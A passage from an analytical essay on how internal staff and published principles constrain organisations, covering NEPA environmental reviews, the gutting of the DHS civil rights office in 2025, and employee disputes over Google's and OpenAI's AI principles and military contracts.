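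So the threat of a lawsuit gives Joan more power over the statement than over the dam. To change the dam, she probably needs other help, such as a manager who cares about the fishery or a public that reads the survey and objects. The estimate is also crude in other ways. For example, a lawsuit can delay a project that the agency eventually wins the right to build, so managers have some reason to avoid even weak cases.

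### Better documents, same projects

In *Effect of NEPA on the Corps of Engineers' New Melones Project*, a case study of a dam in California, Randolph and Ortolano accepted that agencies were writing more impact statements, and perhaps better ones, but doubted whether agencies took the contents seriously when designing projects.

Much of the early evidence supports their doubts. Cortner (1976), in *A Case Analysis of Policy Implementation*, reviewed research on NEPA's first few years and concluded that agencies had complied reluctantly and incompletely. In 1972, the General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had examined seven agencies and found that they weren't using impact statements as an integral part of their decisions. It also looked closely at six statements and found too little attention to environmental effects, alternatives and other agencies' comments. Several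 academic teams likewise found that agencies generally wrote statements to justify projects whose plans were already difficult to change.

Cortner also describes the argument of Joseph Sax, a law professor who thought NEPA had failed by 1973. Sax argued that an agency will choose the option most likely to win funding from Congress and least likely to alienate its friends, and he didn't expect its staff, consultants or sister agencies to challenge that choice. If he was right, Taylor's analysts would learn to write what their managers wanted. But Sax was writing only three years after NEPA took effect, when many of the new posts had barely existed long enough to judge.

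Andrews was more positive. By his count, agencies had produced about 6,000 impact statements in five years, and had halted some projects and modified others as a result, changing designs and sites where this could reduce the harm. But agencies' priorities had hardly changed. Where the harm came from building a dam, a highway or a nuclear plant at all, Andrews found little sign that NEPA had led the government to build fewer of them. An analyst like Joan might therefore get a fish passage added to a dam, but she was unlikely to persuade an agency that builds dams to do something else.

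Andrews also saw an early form of the growth in paperwork that Mallett describes. To satisfy the courts, agencies mentioned every conceivable effect, often burying the important ones under pages of description. *Toward a smarter NEPA*, a 2002 paper by the law professor Bradley Karkkainen, argued that agencies were substituting quantity for quality. In terms of the earlier calculation, they were reducing their chance of losing in court in the easiest way they knew.

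These problems persisted after the law was no longer new. The Council on Environmental Quality's *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997) gathered the views of NEPA's supporters and critics after 25 years. It found that some agencies treated the environmental impact statement as an end in itself, and that agencies sometimes consulted others only after they had effectively decided. But it also found that managers who had learned to use the process could more easily discourage poor proposals and support new ideas. The council oversees NEPA and called it a success, so its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise.

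### The Corps under pressure

The Corps, one of Taylor's two agencies, seems to have adapted better than some others. Cortner reports that Andrews found it initially more responsive to NEPA than the Soil Conservation Service, which also had a water development programme. The Corps was larger and more autonomous, and its work was varied enough that it could change priorities without endangering its survival. It also built bigger projects, whose budgets could more easily cover the cost of environmental studies. If Andrews was right, an analyst's influence depends partly on whether her employer has the money and security to follow her advice.

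For a 1979 Brookings Institution study, Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber followed five Army Corps of Engineers projects to see how district offices responded to environmental concerns and to a 1970 instruction from the Chief of Engineers to involve the public. Johnson (1991) summarises the cases in *Future Infrastructure Responsibilities*.

Near St. Louis, the Corps wanted to build a levee to protect farmland and open some of the flood plain to industry. Residents and interest groups commissioned their own studies and opposed it. After years of public meetings, state and local officials abandoned the levee in 1973–74. In New Orleans, the Corps planned a shipping channel that would have cut through an established neighbourhood and displaced several hundred families. It did little to consult the families during the 1960s, never obtained final funding, and was ordered in 1976 to find a less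 disruptive solution.

The Corps had more success on two creeks north of Berkeley, California. It decided in 1968 that flood control there was not feasible. It reopened the study in 1970, after the federal housing department offered money for storm sewers, and worked with residents and environmental groups on a plan. By 1973 everyone involved supported the plan.

The Corps proposed to clean up the rivers near Cleveland by pumping wastewater out of the area and spraying it on open land. It held more than sixty meetings, but people who lived where the water would go found the idea repulsive. The region's political leaders eventually chose the least controversial and least effective plan.

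Two of these projects stopped and another became acceptable to its opponents, so the Corps did more than improve its documents. But it's hard to credit NEPA's analysts with much of this. In Johnson's summaries, the pressure comes mainly from residents, interest groups and politicians, and the Corps responds to its chief's instruction as well as to the law. The San Francisco office, which handled the creeks, had started involving the public before that instruction. The cases therefore support Taylor's claim about outside pressure better than his claim about analysts. The Cleveland case also shows that listening to the public doesn't always produce the best environmental result.

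### Orme Dam

Espeland saw the analysts' work from much closer. She spent a year as a social analyst on an Orme Dam study by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the American West. She also interviewed participants, did fieldwork at the bureau and on the Fort McDowell reservation, and searched historical records.

The bureau had promoted Orme Dam for more than 40 years. The dam would have stood where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in central Arizona and flooded most of the small reservation where the Yavapai lived. Yet for the first 30 years of planning, the bureau's reports did not mention the Yavapai. Neither did its first impact statement on the wider water project, which it published in 1972, two years after NEPA took effect. One manager asked Espeland, "How were we supposed to know that this law would matter?"

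The bureau took NEPA more seriously once it realised environmental groups could use impact statements against it and once the courts forced agencies to hire new kinds of staff. A 1976 statement by outside consultants finally considered the Yavapai. The consultants reasoned that because the Yavapai had survived earlier forced removals, they would probably survive this one. This conclusion helped unite the community against the dam, and the bureau later withdrew the statement.

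In 1978 the bureau started over with the largest and most expensive study it had ever done. Engineers had dominated the agency since 1902, but planners, sociologists, biologists and decision-making experts ran this study. In *The Struggle for Water*, Espeland (1998) calls these newcomers the New Guard and the older engineers, who were committed to the dam, the Old Guard. The New Guard had to resolve a bitter dispute and apply a law that much of the bureau disliked, while establishing some authority of their own.

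The analysts presented their work as science. They compared several plans, scored the effects of each on common scales, and combined the scores using weights. They also measured the public's preferences. The method let them show courts and opponents that the bureau had considered the alternatives carefully. It also let them include information that the bureau had previously left out because it was hard to quantify or made dams look bad.

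In 1981, Interior Secretary James Watt decided against Orme Dam. The government would instead raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one at a different site. Espeland believes the bureau would surely have built Orme if NEPA had not forced it to prepare alternatives, because nobody would otherwise have devised this compromise. The case is better evidence for Taylor's theory than those from the Corps, because the analysts' work both described the harm and gave the decision-maker another way to get the water and flood protection he wanted.

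The analysts don't deserve all the credit, however. The Yavapai cooperated with the study, but they suspected that the bureau would ignore any finding in their favour, so they also campaigned outside the study. In September 1981, about a quarter of the community marched 32 miles through the desert to the state capitol in Phoenix, attracting broad and sympathetic news coverage. Nobody can know whether Watt would have chosen the same plan without the march.

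The New Guard's method also misrepresented the people it was meant to include. Most Yavapai did not think their land had a price or that anything could compensate them for losing it, but the study put their removal on the same scale as reduced flooding and the relocation of a few non-Indian residents. Because the method measured the future effects of a dam, it had no good way to count history, such as President Theodore Roosevelt's promise that nobody would force the Yavapai from this land again. "Where in all these studies do they say 'You shouldn't break a promise?'" one man asked. The analysts gained influence by describing harm in terms that the bureau and the courts would accept, but those terms left out much of what the Yavapai most wanted to say.

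### Avoiding the full statement

An agency can avoid much of this process by making its project less harmful. It writes an environmental assessment, promises measures that will keep the harm from being significant, and declares that it does not need to prepare a full environmental impact statement. Lawyers call this a mitigated finding of no significant impact.

Karkkainen counts it partly as a success when agencies change projects to avoid a full environmental impact statement under NEPA. As Biber explains in Legal Planet, full statements are burdensome enough that agencies have a strong incentive to design projects that don't need one. Suppose the Forest Service plans a road across a salmon stream. If an analyst says moving the road would avoid a full statement, her manager may agree simply to save time. The salmon benefit without an impact statement or a lawsuit, so anyone who judged NEPA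 only by those would miss this effect.

Avoidance can also do harm. Biber points out that an agency might drop a useful project, such as work in a forest to reduce the risk of fire. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) warned that agencies don't always carry out the measures they promise, and may not check whether the measures worked or tell the public if they do check. Moving a road is a much more reliable improvement than promising to restore a hillside five years later, because anyone can see where the road is.

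The practice is common. In 2010, Mandelker called it agencies' strategy of choice and cited a claim that they used it 90 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how much harm agencies avoided, since some of those projects would have been fairly harmless anyway.

This incentive depends less on the courts than on the time and expense of a full statement. If a statement takes two years, a manager may accept a costly change to avoid it. Under the Interior Department's new 28-day procedure for some energy projects, avoiding the statement would save him at most a few weeks. Faster reviews may therefore remove one of the analyst's better arguments for changing a project, even if the statements are just as good.

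### Who does the work

Taylor's theory also requires analysts to work inside the agency, and many no longer do. In *Recalling the Value of the National Environmental Policy Act*, Bear (2014), a former general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, reported that agencies had cut or abolished many of the small offices that guided their NEPA work. According to Bear, some agencies had handed nearly all of that work to contractors and had few people left who could supervise the contractors. Others had told all their employees to "do NEPA" without training them.

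A contractor may write an adequate statement, but she is less likely than an analyst on the agency's staff to hear about a project while the engineers are still choosing a site, and she may want the agency to hire her again. Bear gives an example of what early discussion inside an agency can achieve. Admiral James Watkins, the energy secretary under President George H. W. Bush, told a congressional committee in 1992 that he had faced strong pressure to select a technology that would have been wrong for the country. He said NEPA helped him resist, because complying with it had prompted his department to discuss alternatives.

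NEPA sets no minimum number or seniority for an agency's environmental analysts, so an agency can lose most of them without breaking the law as long as someone still writes the required environmental impact statements.

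## The civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security

NEPA requires a document but lets each agency decide who writes it. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it instead required a specific official, the Officer for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, because the new department would control the borders, detain immigrants and screen airline passengers. By March 2025 the officer had a staff of 147. The department then ordered the staff to stop work, although Congress had not repealed the statute that set out their duties.

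### Offices of Goodness

Margo Schlanger, a law professor who headed the office in 2010 and 2011, used it as her main example in the article that Vermeule reviewed in Jotwell. *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger, 2014) considers agencies that have a main mission and some other value that limits it. The police, for instance, should prevent crime without infringing anyone's civil rights. Schlanger calls the limiting value "Goodness", whatever it is. Congress can try to make employees throughout the agency care about it by supervising or rewarding them, or it can give a more sympathetic agency a bigger role in the decisions. Schlanger focuses on another approach, in which Congress or the president creates a small office inside the agency to promote the value, which she calls an Office of Goodness.

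In an earlier version, *Offices of Goodness* (2013), Schlanger listed nine tools for the staff of such an office, who cannot give orders. They can join working groups while a policy is still a draft, give advice, and provide training and technical help. If they have clearance authority, colleagues need their approval before issuing a document. They can also review programmes, investigate complaints, meet outside groups, write their own documents and report to Congress. Most of these tools work only if colleagues cooperate, but a published report or a meeting with an outside group can pressure those who don't.

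Schlanger thinks the office needs both influence over its colleagues and commitment to civil rights, and that it is always at risk of losing either. It is powerless without influence, and if it loses its commitment, it has in effect joined the colleagues it was supposed to restrain, which Schlanger calls capture or assimilation.

It can be hard for the office to keep both its influence and its commitment to civil rights. If a civil rights lawyer objects strongly to every draft she sees, her colleagues may stop inviting her to meetings, and she will then learn about policies too late to change them. If she softens her objections so that they keep inviting her, she may gradually stop making any that matter. Schlanger argues that both influence and commitment depend on outside support, much as Taylor argued about environmental analysts. That support can come from Congress, the White House, the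 courts, campaign groups or other agencies.

Outsiders may struggle to recognise capture. Schlanger examined a controversy over the department's searches of travellers' laptops at the border. Civil liberties groups wanted agents to have reasonable suspicion before they searched a device. The civil rights office reviewed the practice and, in a summary released in 2013, concluded that requiring reasonable suspicion would harm operations without improving civil rights. Its staff may have given in to their colleagues or honestly agreed with them after looking at the evidence.

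Schlanger had worked in the office. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, praised her article for drawing on that experience, but the experience may also have made her more sympathetic to the office than an outsider would be.

### What the statute requires

The main provision is section 345 of title 6 of the U.S. Code. The original 2002 law required the civil rights officer to review and assess allegations that the department's employees had abused people's civil rights or profiled them by race, ethnicity or religion. In 2004 Congress added duties to investigate complaints, unless the department's inspector general takes them, and to oversee the department's compliance with civil rights law. The officer must also help the rest of the department develop and review its policies, and must report to Congress every year. A 2007 law added periodic reviews of the department's actions and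 a duty to inform the public about the office's work.

The 2007 law requires the secretary of homeland security to provide the resources necessary for the officer's work, but Congress did not specify how much is necessary or how many staff the officer should have. Apart from the annual report, most of the officer's duties are also harder to check than those in NEPA.

The office could not discipline anyone or make the department adopt its advice. In *Denouncing Into the Void*, Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan (2026) describe this and other weaknesses from the point of view of people who used the office. The three work for the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, and the Kino Border Initiative, which shelters deported migrants in Nogales, Mexico, and has filed many complaints for them. The office received about 3,000 complaints a year. It told advocates that it recorded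 about 70 percent of these in a database to look for patterns, without investigating them.

In the 2023 fiscal year, the office reported 653 recommendations, informal resolutions and pieces of informal advice from its investigations. That total doesn't show how often anyone followed the advice.

### Advice on hospital patients

One investigation led to a change in policy that did not seem to last. The Kino Border Initiative had complained at least three times that the Border Patrol was deporting people from a hospital in Tucson, Arizona, without adequate medical records. The civil rights office investigated and sent five recommendations to Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency. In July 2024 the department accepted four of them, including one that patients should leave with clear discharge papers. Advocates could then cite that commitment when they challenged an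 unsafe deportation.

In May 2025, two months after the civil rights staff had stopped work, the Border Patrol detained a seriously injured woman named Judith. According to Isacson and colleagues, she had surgery, and agents then returned her to Mexico without information about the operation, her medication or the care she would need. The Kino Border Initiative, a shelter, complained, and a US senator's office asked about the case. Seven months later, the shelter learned by email that the department had closed the complaint without investigating.

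This is a single case, reported by the organisation that made the complaint. Agents may sometimes have ignored the policy even when the office was fully staffed. But somebody has to check whether people are following a recommendation of this kind, and by then the office had almost nobody left to do so.

### The 2025 cut

On 6 March 2025, the department asked the federal government's personnel office for permission to cut every ordinary staff position in the civil rights office and in two ombudsman offices that help people with problems in the immigration system or in detention. It said their work did "not advance the national security mission of DHS". Before Secretary Kristi Noem approved the cut, she received a memo that came with a list of the offices' statutory duties. On 21 March, the staff received notices announcing the "dissolution" of their offices.

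These details come from a brief by Public Citizen (2026), which represents three nonprofits that sued the department. The brief is an opponent's account, but it relies largely on the department's own documents and its officials' sworn testimony.

When the staff stopped work, the civil rights office had 778 complaints pending. In the original legal complaint, lawyers at Democracy Forward (2025) wrote that the department had forbidden the staff even to transfer these cases to anyone else. One case concerned the Winn detention centre in Louisiana, where guards had allegedly pepper-sprayed about 200 people in retaliation for a hunger strike. The office had asked for video footage and opened an on-site investigation in 2024. According to Public Citizen, the department has effectively abandoned that investigation.

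The department's spokesperson, Tricia McLaughlin, said that the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement and often functioned as "internal adversaries that slow down operations". Schlanger replied that Congress had created the civil rights office to restrain operations that threatened people's rights. McLaughlin's criticism suggests that the office had kept some of its influence and commitment, since a powerless or captured office would have been unlikely to slow anything down. But it had lost the support of the White House and the department's leaders.

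### What the court did

Three nonprofits that had used the offices to help people sued in April 2025: Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, the Southern Border Communities Coalition and the Urban Justice Center. At hearings in May, an official, Ronald Sartini, told Judge Ana Reyes about a plan to rebuild the civil rights office with 23 employees, plus contractors. He hoped to hire them by the end of June.

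The dismissals were due to take effect on 23 May. That day Reyes refused to block them, but she ordered the department to announce that the offices remained open and would continue to perform their statutory functions, according to Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*. The department put the notices on its website that evening. Most of the staff still lost their jobs, although Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *DHS Reverses Decision to Abolish Three Key Civil Rights Offices* presented the announcement as a reversal.

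Government lawyers told the judge in June, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Status Report* (2025), that Homeland Security was speeding up hiring, seeking to borrow staff from elsewhere and arranging contracts so that the offices could carry out their duties. The nonprofits argued in Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Plaintiffs’ Status Report* that these steps were inadequate. Reyes denied their request for a preliminary injunction as moot in July, and in March 2026 she refused to reconsider, according to Democracy Forward's *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security’s Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights Offices*.

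The rebuilt office was much smaller than Sartini had planned. In December 2025 it had two full-time employees and the equivalent of 25 to 30 full-time contractors. Its acting head, Troup Hemenway, had another full-time job in the department, and Sartini, his deputy, spent much of his time on the two ombudsman offices. Between 21 March and 12 December, the civil rights office received 5,989 complaints and opened investigations into 253 of them, or about 4 percent. It used to investigate about 30 percent, judging by the earlier figure of 70 percent uninvestigated. Since the cut, the office had drafted one recommendation memo but issued none.

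There are also signs that the office has lost its independence. Its investigators now consult the department's lawyers before deciding complaints that the department discriminated against disabled people. None of the 70 such complaints the office received in this period had led to a finding against the department. The same legal office wrote most of the civil rights office's decisions on discrimination complaints from department employees, even though its lawyers would defend the department if an employee appealed. The disability complaints may all have been weak, but Schlanger's theory gives reason to worry about such a role for the department's lawyers.

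### The department's defence

The department accepts that Congress created the offices and gave each of them duties, but denies ever dissolving them. Public Citizen's *Combined Reply in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out and answers the department's arguments. The department says that it cut its workforce and then reorganised the offices around the work that the law requires. It cites a February 2025 order in which the president told agencies to prioritise cutting offices whose functions no statute required.

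The department also argues that Congress left it to decide how many complaints the offices must review, how quickly, and which policies they must examine, because the statutes don't specify these things. It points out that the offices are handling complaints again and have never investigated every complaint. It argues that the nonprofits therefore lack standing, because they cannot show that any particular complaint would have led to an investigation. Even if they have standing, the department says, their claims about complaints are moot because the offices have resumed work.

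The argument about discretion is fairly strong. Section 345 gives a judge no obvious way to decide that 23 employees would be enough and two would not, and the office was already choosing which complaints to investigate, since it investigated only about 30 percent of them.

The claim about reorganisation is much weaker. The department asked Sartini to analyse what the three offices did after Noem had already approved removing every ordinary staff position, and he concluded that all three had been performing functions required by statute. Officials later testified that they had hired so few people because the proposed 2026 budget would not support more. But the department itself had proposed that budget, which cut the civil rights office's funding by about 90 percent. The department also conceded that in early December the three offices were performing only some of their statutory functions.

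The nonprofits' lawyers challenge only the March 2025 decision to dissolve the offices, so that they can avoid the question of how well the office does its work. They accept that the department may have discretion over how thoroughly it reviews policies, but say it has no discretion to stop reviewing them. They also cite a law that forbids the secretary to abolish a unit that Congress established. The department replies that it relied on the laws governing layoffs instead.

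To show standing, the nonprofits argue that the cut has made their ordinary work harder. Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, for example, says that its staff must now visit detention centres more often to get help for clients. If the nonprofits win, the judge could order the offices to resume their neglected duties, but she would find it much harder to ensure that the investigations are thorough or the advice independent.

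In January 2026, the nonprofits asked for a final judgment. The case now bears the name of Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, and Public Citizen's page on it lists no ruling on the request. Outsiders have had trouble learning what the office does. As of March 2026, its latest annual report to Congress covered only the period up to September 2024. After a record rate of reported deaths in immigration custody, American Oversight's *Complaint* (2026) began another lawsuit to find out what capacity the department has to oversee itself.

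Congress may soon apply more pressure. Democrats plan to investigate the department aggressively when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026). The article mentions plans to examine the rapid growth of immigration enforcement and staff cuts at the department's cybersecurity agency. If members of Congress also take up the civil rights office, they can demand its overdue reports and ask officials to justify its size, but the secretary would still decide whom to hire.

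### A mandate without a statute

The environmental justice order shows what can happen when staff have no statute to cite. In February 1994, President Clinton signed Executive Order 12898, requiring each federal agency to identify and address any "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of its work on the health or environment of minority and low-income people. Agencies had to write strategies for doing so, and an interagency group coordinated the work. If Joan had learned that her agency's dam would mainly harm a poor community downstream, she could have cited the order to her manager.

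The community could not have sued to enforce Clinton's order, which was only for the "internal management" of the executive branch. The order created no rights enforceable in court and ruled out judicial review of whether an agency had complied.

NEPA provided a partial way around this. Agencies often included an environmental justice analysis in their impact statements, and in 2004 the D.C. Circuit held that it could review such an analysis as it would the rest of the statement. An agency could therefore lose in court over a poor analysis, even though nobody could sue it under the order for refusing to do one.

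The order remained in force for almost 31 years, including all of George W. Bush's presidency and Donald Trump's first term. Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025, the day after he returned to office. In March the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would close its environmental justice offices. Analysts elsewhere could still describe the harm to a poor community in an impact statement, but they could no longer cite the order as requiring them to do so.

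The civil rights office's statute made the department's position harder to defend, though it did not protect the office's staff. Because Congress had created the office, the nonprofits could argue in court that the secretary had no power to dissolve it, and the department had to deny that it had done so. The department also had to announce that the office was still open, appoint someone to run it and start handling complaints again. A future secretary who wanted a stronger office could hire investigators without waiting for a new law. A future president could also restore the environmental justice order without Congress, but a later president could revoke it just as easily.

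## Published principles at Google and OpenAI

Clinton's order at least applied to every federal agency until another president revoked it. No court enforces the principles that Google and OpenAI have published, and either company can rewrite its own at any time. Employees have still cited them to oppose military contracts, and OpenAI's directors cited the company's mission when they dismissed its chief executive. Most of the employees were engineers and researchers rather than internal safety staff. But safety staff would often have to cite the same texts, so the disputes are good evidence of how much someone like Joan could achieve by citing them.

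### Project Maven

In September 2017, Google agreed to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse video from drones. The company had tried to conceal the deal by working through another contractor, according to The Intercept (2018). After the deal became public, employees began signing a protest letter asking Google to cancel the contract and adopt a clear policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

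Google had no published AI policy for the employees to cite. They appealed instead to its motto, "Don't Be Evil", and rejected the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, as Common Dreams (2018) reported. They also warned that Maven would irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

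Executives answered that the military was using Google's tools for non-offensive tasks that would help save lives. More than 4,600 employees eventually signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June 2018 that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. According to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company; she did not give the motto as the reason.

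Only about 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had signed. Google also gave up little money. Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, though The Intercept found that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been only about 0.2 percent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue.

The employees also got a policy, though it was narrower than the one they had asked for. On 7 June 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI Principles that he called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research", as Digital Trends reported. Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue,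 according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

The principles seem to have influenced at least one large decision. Later in 2018, Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it may have given up less than the full $10 billion.

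### The DeepMind letter of 2024

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders made Google promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used it. The board met once, and Google soon replaced it with a company-wide policy, the AI Principles. TIME reported in August 2024 that Google was selling DeepMind's technology to several governments and militaries as part of its cloud services.

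In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter arguing that any involvement with militaries and weapons makers went against Google's mission statement and its AI Principles. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether such organisations were using Google's cloud, cut off military users, and set up a new body to keep them out in future. The employees were particularly worried about Project Nimbus, a contract worth more than $1 billion under which Google supplies cloud computing to the Israeli government.

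Google replied that it complied with its AI Principles. It said that Nimbus served Israeli ministries that had agreed to Google's terms of service, and that the work was not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. In June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, told staff at a meeting that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Four people told TIME that three months after the letter circulated, the company had granted none of the letter's requests.

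The signatories made up about 5 percent of DeepMind, nearly the same share that had opposed Maven across Alphabet. They could cite a much more specific text than "Don't Be Evil", but it didn't clearly support them. Google had promised not to build weapons, which is different from promising not to sell general-purpose software to an army. It had also reserved the right to build technology that might cause harm if it concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

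Google would have judged its own compliance even if its principles had been clearer. Employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company can see little of what its government customers do, so it may not be able to tell whether they are breaking its rules. If Joan had signed the letter, she could not have asked anyone outside Google to decide whether the principles covered Nimbus. In a similar dispute over NEPA, a federal agency would have to defend its position to a judge.

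### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, and it did not need anyone's consent to do so. Its rivals OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had already loosened their restrictions on military work in 2024, according to *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement and later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required the benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind at the time, disputes this in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner argues that a principle should commit a company in advance, and that nobody can violate a principle of deciding each case as it comes. Google was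 already weighing benefits against risks in 2018, as Hassabis says, but its ban on weapons was separate from that test. An employee could cite the ban without first winning an argument about risks and benefits.

### Appeals in 2026

Early in 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using its products. Turner, who had been campaigning against Google's contracts with immigration agencies, then tried to keep Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms.

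He thought that Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned, but that it might listen to a few people who would be hard to replace. In February he organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and collected about 250 signatures within a day or two. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March Dean joined more than 30 other Google and OpenAI employees in a legal brief backing Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Some Pentagon officials worried that Google might abandon a deal as it had abandoned Maven, according to a New York Times article that Turner quotes.

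Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for overseeing military contracts. It would have required human control over each use of force and banned the use of AI to profile people who weren't already under investigation. A seven-person body of senior staff would have advised Dean and Pichai on contracts. Dean and Pichai could have overruled the body, but Google's AI employees would have learned of it in an annual report, and the company would have had to give notice before dissolving the body. Turner designed these rules so that Google could not weaken them as quietly as it had weakened its principles. He sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner spoke to some of their subordinates but never received an evaluation.

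In late April, about 600 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified military work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). People involved told The Irish Times that two-fifths of the signatories worked in the AI division and that more than 18 were principals, directors or vice-presidents (*Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, 2026). Google signed a deal for such work within days of the letter.

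The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google cannot veto lawful military decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The Next Web pointed out that Google would also struggle to detect misuse, because classified networks are not connected to its own systems.

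Much of this account comes from Turner, who was deeply involved and acknowledges that readers can't verify what he says about private conversations. But the terms of the contract and the size of the protest don't depend on his word. His belief that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign is much more speculative.

Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android operating system, left Google over the deal. Mayrhofer said that Google's management had lost its moral compass. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. According to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts for compliance with its AI Principles. Google could say this truthfully because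 it had already removed from those principles the promise that the employees cared about most.

Google's internal review can still stop some military work. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg and described by Turner show that the decision followed an ethics review. The reviewers knew what the drone software was for, whereas a contract that allows any lawful use gives them no particular use to examine.

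### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter formally remains in place, while Google has dropped its weapons pledge. In the charter, OpenAI states a fiduciary duty to humanity, then promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise "broad benefit". There is no obvious way to test whether OpenAI has met its duty to humanity, because almost any product will help some people and harm others.

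OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is more precise. OpenAI made it because it worried that the final stage of building AGI would become a race that left too little time for safety. The rival would have to be "value-aligned" and safety-conscious, and a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that it would succeed within two years. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 OpenAI post, presented this promise as one way the company's structure encouraged a good outcome.

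To use the promise in an argument with her manager, Joan would have to show that a rival was close enough to building AGI, that its values were acceptable and that it took safety seriously. OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether these conditions were met. Her manager could also reply that OpenAI was more careful than the rival, so stepping aside would make the world less safe, and the charter includes no way to settle that disagreement.

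The charter's status is now unclear. It was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, as the company's agreement with California requires. But in its public policy agenda that month, OpenAI (2026) said that its work "is guided by" the five principles Altman had published in April, and did not mention the charter. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. That goes slightly further than the agenda and the principles, neither of which withdraws the promise to do so.

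The closest the new principles come to the charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it is a prediction. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. That could involve a pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Altman promised to be transparent about changes to the principles, but he did not explain in that post what had become of the promise to assist a rival. An employee can still cite the charter, but her manager can answer that the company now works from different principles.

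### November 2023

The most serious test of OpenAI's mission came from its directors rather than its staff. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes a former director's later explanation that the aim was to make OpenAI more able to achieve its mission. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote them out, and neither Microsoft nor the other investors could overrule them.

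But the directors couldn't run the company without its employees, who owned equity in its for-profit arm. Investors were preparing to buy some of that equity at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest on the day of the dismissal. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory.

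Microsoft also said it had jobs for any of their colleagues who wanted to follow. This made a mass resignation much more believable, because employees who left could expect to keep working together, with the computers they needed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed too.

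If the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff, while its researchers built the same technology at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's mission didn't apply. Within five days the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and most of those who had dismissed him left the board.

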